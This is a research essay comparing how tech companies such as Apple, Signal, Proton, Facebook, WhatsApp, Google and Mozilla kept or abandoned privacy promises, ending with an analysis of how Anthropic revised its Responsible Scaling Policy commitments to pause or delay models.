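In April 2021 Apple began enforcing App Tracking Transparency (ATT), a rule that requires iPhone and iPad apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. An app that gets permission can read the device's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same device in different apps. PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, cites reports that 11 to 15 per cent of people agreed to tracking after the launch, and an industry average of 38 per cent in early 2026.

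Other companies bore most of the cost. In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would reduce the company's revenue that year by "on the order of $10 billion", according to a transcript released by the US Department of Justice (2023). That is almost 9 per cent of the roughly $115 billion Meta earned from advertising in 2021 (Fortune, 2022). Wehner said the estimate could not be precise, and it covered all of Apple's recent changes to the iPhone's software, not just ATT. Meta was also losing younger users to competitors and had a reason to blame Apple for disappointing results.

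Apple lost little by comparison, because it generally gets no share of the advertising revenue that apps earn. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app, so it could have gained if developers had replaced advertising with charges. PPC Land reports that a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler found almost no sign that they did. The rule raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in 10,000.

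Apple also sells ads, mostly in its App Store, and European competition authorities objected to the more lenient rules it set for itself.

| Country | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | March 2025 | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy | December 2025 | Fine of €98.6 million |
| Germany | August 2026 | No fine; binding changes for seven years |
| Poland | October 2026 | Binding changes |

The French case concerned how many times an app had to ask users for permission to track them. Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* explains that Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law, so apps had to show a second one. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. For its own advertising, Apple asked only once, and before a software update in 2021 it had not asked at all. The authority found that this arrangement hurt small publishers most, since Meta and Google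 have plenty of data of their own. France's privacy regulator advised that Apple could fix the problem with small changes and protect users just as well. Apple appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal had not yet ruled on the merits in April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. Paganini (2025) reports in *Italian regulator rules Apple’s ATT feature limits competition* that the Italian authority also found that Apple had abused a dominant position.

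The German authority looked more closely at the wording of Apple's prompts. It thought the prompt for other companies steered people towards refusing, and the one for Apple's own advertising towards agreeing. Apple rejected this view but agreed to remove a warning symbol of a raised hand and the word "tracking". App makers will get up to 4,000 characters to argue for personalised advertising, instead of a sentence or two. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, Dachwitz (2026) expects users to face longer and more complicated prompts. In Poland, Apple promised similarly neutral notices, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

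Apple told the German authority that it competes by offering a high level of privacy. The authority accepted that even a company with great market power may protect users more than the law requires, as long as it does not favour its own products. So a dominant company can still compete on privacy in Germany, but regulators may change a promise that makes competitors bear its costs.

ATT is weak evidence that Apple will keep a promise at its own expense, though it has cost Apple some money. Besides the fines, Apple faces a $2.7 billion British class action (AppleInsider, *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action*, 2026), and the German advertising association ZAW (2026) expects further claims for damages. In November 2025 Apple said that "intense pressure" could force it to withdraw the feature in Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App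 Tracking Transparency*, 2025), but it has kept a weaker version instead.

### Promises that would have cost Apple money

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser. A US court that ruled against Google in 2024 put the 2022 payments at about $20 billion, roughly seventy times the French and Italian fines combined. Google earns that money back from search advertising, which relies partly on the kind of data collection that Apple criticises. Wehner pointed out to investors that ATT covers apps but not browsers, so search ads could still use far more outside data than Meta's ads could. He said Google's payments gave Apple an incentive to keep the rules that way.

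Wehner was speaking for a competitor with a grievance, but Apple has not chosen a more private default search engine for its users, as a company that put privacy ahead of revenue could. Apple's executives say in its defence that Google has the best search engine, Safari blocks many trackers, and users can choose another default.

Apple faced a different test under Chinese law. In 2018 it handed operation of its online storage service, iCloud, in mainland China to a local company, GCBD, and began to keep the encryption keys for those accounts in the country. Customers' photos and documents are also stored there, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple said it had to comply with Chinese law to offer the service. In 2014 its chief executive, Tim Cook, had told ABC News that the American government "doesn't have access to our servers", as quoted by MacAnorak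 (2026) in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*. If Apple had refused to comply in China, it might have lost its iCloud business there and put its phone sales at risk, whereas the harm from complying fell on its users there.

Apple has resisted the British government harder, though with mixed results. By default, Apple holds the keys to most iCloud data and can unlock it for the police. Its optional Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keeps the keys to backups, photos and notes only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot unlock them. In early 2025 the government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. The Washington Post reported that the notice required access to the encrypted data of users worldwide.

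Apple could have built a backdoor, stopped offering ADP in Britain, or given up its British iCloud business. In February 2025 it stopped new British users from turning ADP on. Apple's support page says the company has "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product and never will. Apple kept that promise in the literal sense, and users in other countries kept ADP. But Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied, since it can now unlock the backups of most British users. Withdrawing ADP allowed Apple to avoid building a backdoor without losing a large market.

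Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026 with the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the notice exists. It expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. A government spokesperson said that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". The law may prevent a company from keeping a privacy promise even when the company is determined to keep it despite the cost.

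Public criticism did make Apple back down in one case. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check each photo for a match with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading it to iCloud. After about thirty matches, Apple's staff would review the images and could report the user. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that a government could force Apple to use the same system to search for other material, such as political images. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022, on the day it announced Advanced Data Protection.

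The critics could act quickly because Apple had described the system in detail before switching it on, so the detection probability was close to 1. Dropping the plan also cost Apple almost no revenue. But keeping a privacy promise can harm third parties, and this decision may have seriously harmed abused children, since the scans could have exposed some of the people sharing images of them.

### Data that a company cannot hand over

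The British order immediately stopped new users from turning on ADP. People who turned it on before February 2025 still have it almost two years later, because its design gives Apple no way to turn it off for them. Apple says they will eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, but it had set no deadline by late November 2026. In *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, Tsai (2026) wonders whether Apple will ever enforce this requirement.

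Signal has taken this approach further than Apple. It promises that only the people in a conversation can read it, and its app encrypts every message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. Signal also avoids storing information about who talks to whom. When a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected. No penalty could have forced it to hand over messages or contact lists, because it had none.

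Signal's promise is weaker beyond the messages themselves. Signal still requires a phone number to register, and until 2024 users had to show that number to the people they messaged. In August 2022 attackers broke into Twilio, the company that sent Signal's registration codes, and may have obtained the numbers of about 1,900 users. The messages stayed secret because Twilio never had them. For about a year, until April 2021, Signal also stopped publishing updates to its server code, which made that code harder for outsiders to inspect. The gap did not expose what users wrote, because the encryption happens on their phones.

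Whether a company can keep a privacy promise depends heavily on which data its design protects, as the Swiss company Proton shows. Proton encrypts stored emails so that it can't read them, and its website used to say that by default it kept no logs of users' IP addresses, which can link an account to an internet connection. In 2021, French police investigating climate activists sought help from the Swiss authorities, who ordered Proton to start logging one account's IP address. Proton complied and handed over the address, and the police made an arrest.

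Proton said it could not appeal the order. Its claim about its default practice had been accurate, since a default can be changed, but many users had understood it as a guarantee. Proton then rewrote the claim. The user suffered the consequences of the broken expectation. The same police, acting under the same law, could not get the contents of the account's encrypted emails from Proton, because it could start recording the address but could not decrypt the stored messages.

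This makes technical design the best supported of the three explanations, but it has limits. An email from an ordinary provider usually reaches Proton in readable form, and Proton encrypts it on arrival, so the sender and recipient have to trust Proton not to keep a readable copy. A company can also change its software to weaken the protection, though Signal and Proton publish the code of their apps, which gives outside experts a chance to notice. No design prevents a company from withdrawing the product, as new British iCloud users have found.

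### Earning money without the data

All four companies can earn or raise money without building profiles of their users, so this alone can't explain why they kept some promises and compromised on others. But it does remove an everyday temptation to exploit user data. Apple sells devices and Proton sells subscriptions, so neither has to mine users' photos or emails to make money.

DuckDuckGo comes closest to a conventional advertising business. It promises not to track its users and chooses advertisements to match the search. Someone who searches for car insurance sees advertisements for car insurance, regardless of who they are or what they searched for before. DuckDuckGo gives up the extra revenue that personal profiles might bring, but it has been profitable for years.

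DuckDuckGo made an exception to its privacy promise for a supplier, Microsoft, which provides many of its search results and advertisements. In May 2022 the security researcher Zach Edwards found that DuckDuckGo's mobile browser, which the company advertised as blocking trackers, allowed some Microsoft tracking scripts to load on other companies' websites. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, said that its contract with Microsoft prevented the browser from blocking them. The exception did not affect the search engine, and the browser restricted Microsoft's trackers in other ways. But users had no easy way to discover the exception, and they bore any loss of privacy it caused.

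Within three months of the discovery, DuckDuckGo had renegotiated and begun to block most of the scripts. It kept an exception for measuring whether people who click on its advertisements go on to buy something. The episode suggests that reputation can work quickly when outsiders can check the product. Edwards needed only a phone and some technical skill to see which scripts the browser loaded. Such a test could not have revealed whether DuckDuckGo was secretly keeping records of searches on its own servers.

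Privacy has not made DuckDuckGo large. Statcounter, which measures web traffic, estimated its share of searches worldwide at less than 1 per cent in 2025, against about 90 per cent for Google. In Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's model, a small share for the private company indicates that users' willingness to pay is low. That could explain DuckDuckGo's small share, but so could Google's better-known products and its payments to be the default search engine. Weinberg testified in the American case against Google that Apple had considered making DuckDuckGo the default for Safari's private browsing mode. John Giannandrea, then an Apple executive, testified that he opposed the idea, partly because he suspected that DuckDuckGo's reliance on Microsoft made it less private than it claimed.

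Signal has no advertising and doesn't charge for messages, and only some of its users donate. Each new user, including the millions who joined in January 2021, adds to its bill for registration texts, storage and bandwidth. In 2023 Signal estimated that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, provided the first $50 million when he helped set up the Signal Foundation in 2018. Donors therefore pay for a promise that mostly benefits other people, and Signal could run short of money even if it keeps that promise.

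### Owners who cannot sell

Signal has no shareholders who would gain by selling it to an advertising company, because a non-profit foundation controls it. Proton adopted a related structure in June 2024, when its founders gave a new non-profit, the Proton Foundation, enough shares to make it the main shareholder. Proton is still a business that has to earn a profit, but the foundation can block a takeover that would conflict with its mission, so a buyer can no longer get control just by offering the founders enough money.

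None of these episodes properly tests whether non-profit control protects privacy promises. Proton faced a court order in 2021 that would have bound a foundation just as firmly. DuckDuckGo's exception came from a supplier contract that a foundation could also have signed. Having ordinary shareholders may explain why Apple keeps taking Google's money, but it did not stop Apple from introducing ADP. To find out, we would need to see Signal or Proton refuse a very generous offer, or survive a cash shortage without exploiting users' data.

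Ownership may matter most in how a company responds to governments. In 2023 Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said Signal would leave the United Kingdom rather than weaken its encryption to comply with a proposed law. Signal would lose users but hardly any revenue, since it sells them so little. If Apple left, it would lose sales of phones, computers and subscriptions, and its directors would have to justify that to shareholders. Signal's threat was therefore easier to believe than the same threat from Apple would be, though it was never tested because Britain did not force Signal to choose.

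All four companies are still in business and still advertise privacy, so they are a biased sample. Comparing them with companies that began with similar promises and later abandoned them would show more clearly whether money or ownership determined which promises were kept.

The most reliable way for a company to keep a privacy promise is to make the data inaccessible even to itself, but this method suits some AI promises better than others. An AI provider can delete a customer's prompts so that it has nothing to hand over later, although its computers normally have to read each prompt to answer it. A promise to test models before release is different because the company must do expensive testing each time, and encryption cannot stop it from releasing its own model early.

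## How have companies gone back on privacy promises?

Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser) all made privacy promises that they later broke, weakened or withdrew. Many users objected because their own data was at stake, but there is little sign that many left.

### How Facebook came to track its users

Facebook ended 2004, its first year, with about 1 million users, while its rival MySpace had 5 million. *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) argues that Facebook overtook MySpace partly by offering more privacy, and took that privacy away once users had no alternative.

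MySpace and Facebook were both free, so they could not compete on price. By default, anyone could view a MySpace profile, and news reports were linking the site to sexual assaults and murders. Facebook at first admitted only people with a university email address and showed their profiles only to friends and fellow students. It also promised in its 2004 privacy policy, "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information."

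Cookies are small files that a website saves on a visitor's computer to recognise the computer later. A company can normally read its cookies only when someone visits its own site. But if a newspaper adds Facebook's code to its pages, each reader's browser also contacts Facebook, which can learn which article the reader opened. Facebook could connect this information to its users' names, while most advertising companies could connect it only to an anonymous number.

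Facebook first tried to use such information openly in November 2007, with a product called Beacon. When someone rented a film from a partner's website, for example, Beacon announced it to their Facebook friends unless the renter clicked "No, Thanks". A Facebook executive told the *New York Times* that the company received no information about people who declined. Within hours, the security researcher Stefan Berteau showed that it did, even when they had logged out of Facebook. Users signed petitions and sued, and the retailer Overstock withdrew from the scheme. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised within a month and let users turn Beacon off, and the company later closed it.

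In 2009 Facebook promised its users a vote on future changes to its privacy policy. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of users took part. In late 2012 Facebook proposed several changes, including abolishing the votes. About 589,000 people voted, 88 per cent of them against the changes. The voters made up less than 0.06 per cent of Facebook's billion users, so the result was not binding, and Facebook went ahead with the changes.

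By then, millions of websites carried Facebook's Like button, which relied on the same kind of code as Beacon. Outside researchers had found that the button sent Facebook information about people who never clicked it. Facebook had repeatedly said it did not use this information to target ads. In June 2014, it announced that it would start doing so.

Most of Facebook's early rivals had closed or shrunk by 2014. Srinivasan compares the loss of privacy to a monopolist raising prices, except that Facebook took more data from its users instead of charging them money. Facebook kept gaining users, although in 2018 American consumers rated it lower for satisfaction than almost every American airline.

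### Was privacy really the reason?

Privacy was only one of Facebook's attractions. Srinivasan acknowledges that users also liked its design and its use of real names, and that launching at universities helped. Students may have valued the network's exclusivity as much as its privacy. She cites a study of more than 4,000 students on Facebook in which only 1.2 per cent had changed their privacy settings. They may have liked the strict defaults or seldom thought about privacy.

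Srinivasan's argument also doesn't explain why a more private network didn't beat Facebook after Beacon, as an Antitrust Reading Group (2019) noticed. MySpace advertised better privacy controls in 2010 but kept losing ground. Srinivasan could reply that people's friends were already on Facebook by then. If so, competition had stopped protecting users' privacy several years before 2014, when she thinks Facebook's monopoly was complete.

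Facebook's retreat over Beacon is also weak evidence that it feared losing users. The largest petition gathered 50,000 signatures within days, but they came from about one in a thousand accounts. Facebook had other reasons to back down, including lawsuits and nervous business partners. It kept collecting information through the Like button even while it had strong rivals, so competition may have limited how it openly used the data but not how much it gathered. Facebook went public in 2012, so shareholder pressure could explain the 2014 change just as well as the disappearance of its rivals.

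*Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*, a column published by BloombergQuint, calls Srinivasan's history "selective, although not inaccurate", which seems fair. Her legal conclusion is more controversial. *Facebook Is Not An Illegal Monopoly* (Limarzi, 2020) disputes it, and in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the US government had not proved that Facebook's owner, Meta, holds a monopoly in social networking. But the judge was considering a market that by then included TikTok, and a company that isn't a monopoly can still ignore its users' wishes if they find it hard enough to leave.

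### WhatsApp under a new owner

Jan Koum and Brian Acton started the messaging app WhatsApp in 2009 after years at Yahoo, where their work included selling advertising. According to Sequoia Capital's *WhatsApp Milestone*, written by one of their investors, Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" WhatsApp charged $1 a year after a free first year, while all its direct competitors in early 2011 relied on advertising. Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* reprints Koum's statement to users that their data "isn't even in the picture".

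In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion, or about $42 for each of WhatsApp's 450 million users. That equaled 42 years of subscription fees at $1 a year. WhatsApp was gaining a million users a day, which made the price more reasonable, but Facebook would still have struggled to earn it back from the fee alone.

In March, Koum tried to reassure users in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*, writing that WhatsApp would remain independent and that "our principles will not change". He said only that the company had "no plans" to collect new kinds of data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned both companies that WhatsApp's existing promises would still bind them after the sale. They would need users' consent to change how they used data they had already collected. For data collected later, the agency only recommended letting users opt out.

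WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee in January 2016, when it had nearly a billion users. It explained that many of them had no bank card (Fortune, 2016). But without the fee, WhatsApp needed another source of income. In August it announced that it would give Facebook its users' phone numbers and information about how they used the app, partly to improve advertising. *What's up with WhatsApp* (Shiloh, 2016) notes that the company presented this as a way to help people communicate with businesses. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising. In November, under pressure from regulators, Facebook suspended this use of the data in Europe.

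Facebook told the European Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (European Commission, 2017) reports the Commission's finding that the matching was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. The fine, less than 1 per cent of the purchase price, punished Facebook for misleading the regulator but did not restore the promise to users. The Commission let its approval of the sale stand because it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had expected users to keep a wide choice of other messaging apps.

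WhatsApp introduced advertisements in June 2025, eleven years after Facebook bought it. Fortune (2025) reports that they appear in the Status feature, where people post photos and videos that disappear. Both founders had left years earlier, and according to TechCentral, Zuckerberg had long been under pressure to make money from the app. But WhatsApp still encrypts messages as Signal does, so the advertisements cannot be based on what people write in them.

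### Why so few people left WhatsApp

In January 2021, WhatsApp told its users that they must accept a new privacy policy. Millions installed Signal or Telegram, two other messaging apps. WhatsApp said the changes affected only messages to businesses, and it postponed the deadline from February to May. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that much of the data sharing that alarmed people had begun in 2016, more than four years before many users reacted. Switching to Telegram may not have protected users' privacy. *Narratives* (2022), a study of online discussions about privacy, notes that Telegram's own policy allowed it to collect user data.

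Carla Griggio, a computer scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and her co-authors surveyed 1,525 WhatsApp users in Mexico, Spain, South Africa and the United Kingdom to study what happened next. They presented the results at CHI 2022, a conference on how people use computers. According to the university's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?*, 25.97 per cent wanted to switch to other apps because of the new policy, but only a quarter of them succeeded.

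| | Share of those surveyed | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to switch | 26% | 396 |
| Succeeded in switching | 6.5% | 99 |
| Uninstalled WhatsApp | 0.5% | 8 |

Most of the people who succeeded must therefore have kept WhatsApp on their phones alongside the new app. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and four countries cannot represent all of WhatsApp's users. Still, the gap between how many people wanted to leave and how many did is far too large to be due to chance.

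Griggio and her co-authors attribute it mainly to network effects, which make a product more useful to each person as more people use it. Suppose someone has 50 contacts on WhatsApp and values being able to reach each one at 1, and the better privacy of a rival app at 10. If she switches alone, she loses 50 and gains 10. If all 50 contacts switch with her, she gains 10 and loses nothing. Everyone in the group might therefore prefer the rival app but stay on WhatsApp because each is waiting for the others to move.

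Installing a second app doesn't solve this problem. If her contacts install the rival app but keep WhatsApp, she can still reach all 50 of them on WhatsApp, so leaving makes sense only once more than 40 are on the rival app. If they delete WhatsApp when they move, leaving makes sense once more than 20 have moved, because each departure also makes WhatsApp less useful to her. Hardly anyone in the survey deleted WhatsApp, so those who moved put little pressure on their friends to follow.

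Switching costs are the trouble and expense of changing products, and a person can face them even when it doesn't matter which product other people use. Someone who leaves WhatsApp may have to give up old conversations and learn a new app. Griggio and her co-authors also found that people missed particular features and disliked losing control over which contacts they talked to in which app.

When so few customers leave, a company has little reason to keep a promise. The patient company in the earlier example makes a profit of 10 per period after paying to keep its promise. If customers discovered every breach and all left, the company would gain by breaking the promise only if that saved it more than 90 per period. If a breach cost it only 0.5 per cent of its profit, it would gain from any saving above 0.45. The number of uninstalls probably understates WhatsApp's loss somewhat, because people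 who moved some of their conversations elsewhere used it less.

Network effects are much weaker for AI assistants than for messaging apps, since a person can use Claude or ChatGPT whether or not their friends do. Dissatisfied individuals can therefore leave an AI company more easily, though businesses that have built software around one company's models still have to spend time and money to switch.

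### Google joins browsing records to names

DoubleClick, an advertising network, recorded which websites people visited. In 1999 it caused an uproar by buying a company that held people's names and addresses, and it sold that company at a loss after an FTC investigation. When Google bought DoubleClick in 2007, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said privacy would be the company's "number one priority" in designing new kinds of advertising. For nearly a decade, Google kept DoubleClick's browsing records separate by default from the names in its own users' accounts, even after it began sharing data between services such as Gmail and its search engine in 2012.

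In the summer of 2016, Google dropped its promise to keep DoubleClick's browsing data separate from personally identifiable information by default. ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking* explains that Google crossed out the promise in its privacy policy and wrote instead that it "may" combine the two. DoubleClick's technology was on half of the million most popular websites, so Google could then connect a large part of a person's browsing with their name.

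Google asked existing users for permission and said nothing would change for those who did not agree. But the request had titles such as "Some new features for your Google account", and Google turned the setting on by default for new accounts. At first, journalists at *Wired* and the *New York Times* described the change as giving users more control over advertisements. ProPublica did not publish its critical report until October. Google had announced the change, yet few people seem to have understood that it was withdrawing a promise.

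Google said it was adapting to people's use of several devices. An account used on both a laptop and a phone can show that they belong to the same person, which a cookie on the laptop can't do. Facebook had begun to use named browsing records for advertising two years earlier, so Google's promise also prevented it from offering advertisers something its rival sold. Competition seems to have weakened a privacy commitment in this case, though Google did not give it as a reason.

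Google does not appear to have lost many users over the change, since it still dominated web search nine years later. Leaving Google altogether would have meant giving up an email address and stored files as well as a search engine. Google's paying customers were advertisers, who stood to benefit from the change.

### Mozilla and the meaning of "sell"

Mozilla, which is owned by a non-profit foundation, has long promoted its Firefox browser as a private alternative to competitors. Its website used to include a question about whether Firefox sold personal data, which Mozilla answered with "Nope. Never have, never will" and "That's a promise." Mozilla deleted this answer, quoted in Forrester's *Firefox Goes Off Brand*, when it introduced new terms of use in February 2025.

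Two days after announcing the terms, Mozilla defended the deletion in *An update on our terms of use* (2025). It said that it did not sell data "in the way that most people think about" selling, but that some laws define the word more broadly. In California, a business can "sell" personal information by making it available to another business in return for anything valuable, not just money. Mozilla shares some data with partners in connection with the advertisements and sponsored suggestions that help pay for Firefox. It said that before sharing data, it removes potentially identifying details, combines many people's data or uses other technical protections.

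If this account is right, Mozilla changed only its description of its practices. California's law may even have led a fairly careful company to withdraw a promise that its users liked. But Mozilla had chosen to make an absolute promise about the future while its browser needed advertising income. A narrower promise, such as never to give advertisers data that identifies a user, might have lasted longer. In July 2026, Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice* again included a similar claim, "What little we do know, we never sell," but without the earlier words "never will".

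Many users were furious, partly about a licence in the new terms that seemed to give Mozilla broad rights over anything they typed into Firefox. One replied to Mozilla's *Information about the New Terms of Use and Updated Privacy Notice* (2025) by telling the company to remove the terms or "lose at least half your users". LWN (2025) quotes the security writer Michael Taggart, who thought Mozilla had been clumsy but was probably not "going evil". Mozilla rewrote the licence within days to make clear that it did not own what users typed (Wheeler, *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input*, 2025).

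Firefox users can leave more easily than WhatsApp users, because most websites work in any browser. That may help explain Mozilla's quick response. But angry comments don't measure how many people left. The most popular alternative is Chrome, which belongs to Google, so someone who cares about privacy might trust Mozilla less and still prefer Firefox.

### Four routes to a reversal

The table gives the route that seems to have mattered most in each case.

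| Company | Main route | Effect of users' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Market power | Helped to stop Beacon in 2007, but not advertising based on tracking in 2014 |
| WhatsApp | Change of owner | Delayed the 2021 policy |
| Google | Revenue pressure | No visible effect |
| Mozilla | Redefinition of terms | Led to clearer terms, but did not immediately restore the promise |

Revenue played a part in all four cases, but some companies needed the money more than others. Facebook already kept about 30 per cent of its revenue as profit in 2010, well before it began using tracking for advertising. Mozilla depended on Google for most of its income, so it had a stronger reason to look for new sources.

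A promise that depends on its makers' personal beliefs is particularly at risk when a company changes owners. Users had chosen WhatsApp partly because of Koum and Acton's promise to reject advertising. The two founders may have been sincere, but after selling control to Facebook, they could not make it share their view.

Redefining terms can protect a company from punishment by making a reversal harder to recognise. Facebook could truthfully say that it was not using the Like button for advertising while collecting the data that would later let it do so. Google presented a loss of privacy as a set of new features. In the earlier model, such wording lowers the probability of detection even when the company publishes the new policy.

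Far fewer people left than objected in the episodes where both were measured. Only in the Beacon episode did the company give up its plan, and even then the fear of losing users was one of several pressures on it.

Famous reversals are a biased sample of privacy promises, however. Journalists and researchers have little reason to write about a promise that a company quietly keeps, and they may never discover a breach that it hides well. Looking only at reversals can also make the fear of losing customers seem weaker than it is. A company that expects half its customers to leave if it drops a promise will probably keep it, so reversals should be most common where managers expect few to leave. A fairer test would take every company that made a certain promise in a given year and track which ones kept it over the next decade.

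## Have AI companies kept safety promises that became expensive?

AI developers' safety promises are only a few years old, but some have already become expensive enough to test whether developers will keep them. The best documented is Anthropic's commitment, in the September 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The company withdrew that commitment in February 2026 but still delayed its next model nine months later.

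### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a set threshold, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. These safeguards were grouped into numbered levels. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) includes software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model. In a post about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It had therefore committed to safeguards without being able to estimate their cost.

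Anthropic's safety commitments were affordable at first. The company applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025 and describes their cost as reasonable. It says that when it has been unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it has added the safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic also kept changing the terms, and it lists many of the changes on a public page (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 first applied, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that an employee stealing a model was less likely than many people tricking one into helping them.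 The changes were small, and outsiders know about the late tests only because Anthropic reported them. But in both cases the company loosened a requirement that it had just missed or was about to face.

By early 2026 a more demanding requirement was close to taking effect. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this point, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy that contained the requirement.

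### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes a strong argument, at each threshold, that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and security good enough to resist most state-backed hackers. Anthropic had previously presented some of these measures as its own commitments, but it now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

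Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" but reports whether it has met them. A new Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is going ahead with them.

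Anthropic has mostly done what it said it would on both its risk reports and its safety roadmap. It published one risk report in February and another in August. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), examines at length how Anthropic's models might cause harm. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. But Anthropic chose the goals and graded the results itself, and meeting the goals did not require it to hold back a product.

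Appendix A of the policy contains the remaining promises to delay, which depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' precautions, delaying if necessary |
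| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A delay costs Anthropic relatively little in these situations. With a long lead, it can wait without being overtaken, and if all its rivals are careful, they are paying for precautions too. The appendix doesn't cover a close race against a careless competitor, where a promise would cost the most. For example, Anthropic hasn't promised anything for a case where it cannot show that its new model is safe and a competitor with weak safeguards is six weeks behind. Customers would also struggle to detect a breach, because Anthropic decides for itself whether its evidence about rivals is "clear" or "strong".

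In the model by Han and his co-authors, developers that made conditional promises like this did well by also punishing anyone who signed a commitment and then broke it. Anthropic has no similar way to punish a competitor.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In the first revision, on 2 April, it added that it might pause even in cases that the appendix does not cover. The wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that it would "strongly consider pausing". The company describes the April change as a clarification, since it was always free to pause. That is true, but being free to pause does not commit it to pausing. Other revisions both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it stopped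 guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted reports, and instead promised access to at least 200 employees.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

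Anthropic also gives practical reasons. Its tests had not produced the clear warnings that it had hoped would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are harmless, but passing does not prove them dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that higher levels could require. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

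Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by not letting them train more capable models until the safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this could backfire. If crossing a threshold means a very costly response or even a pause, a company has a reason to decide that it has not crossed it.

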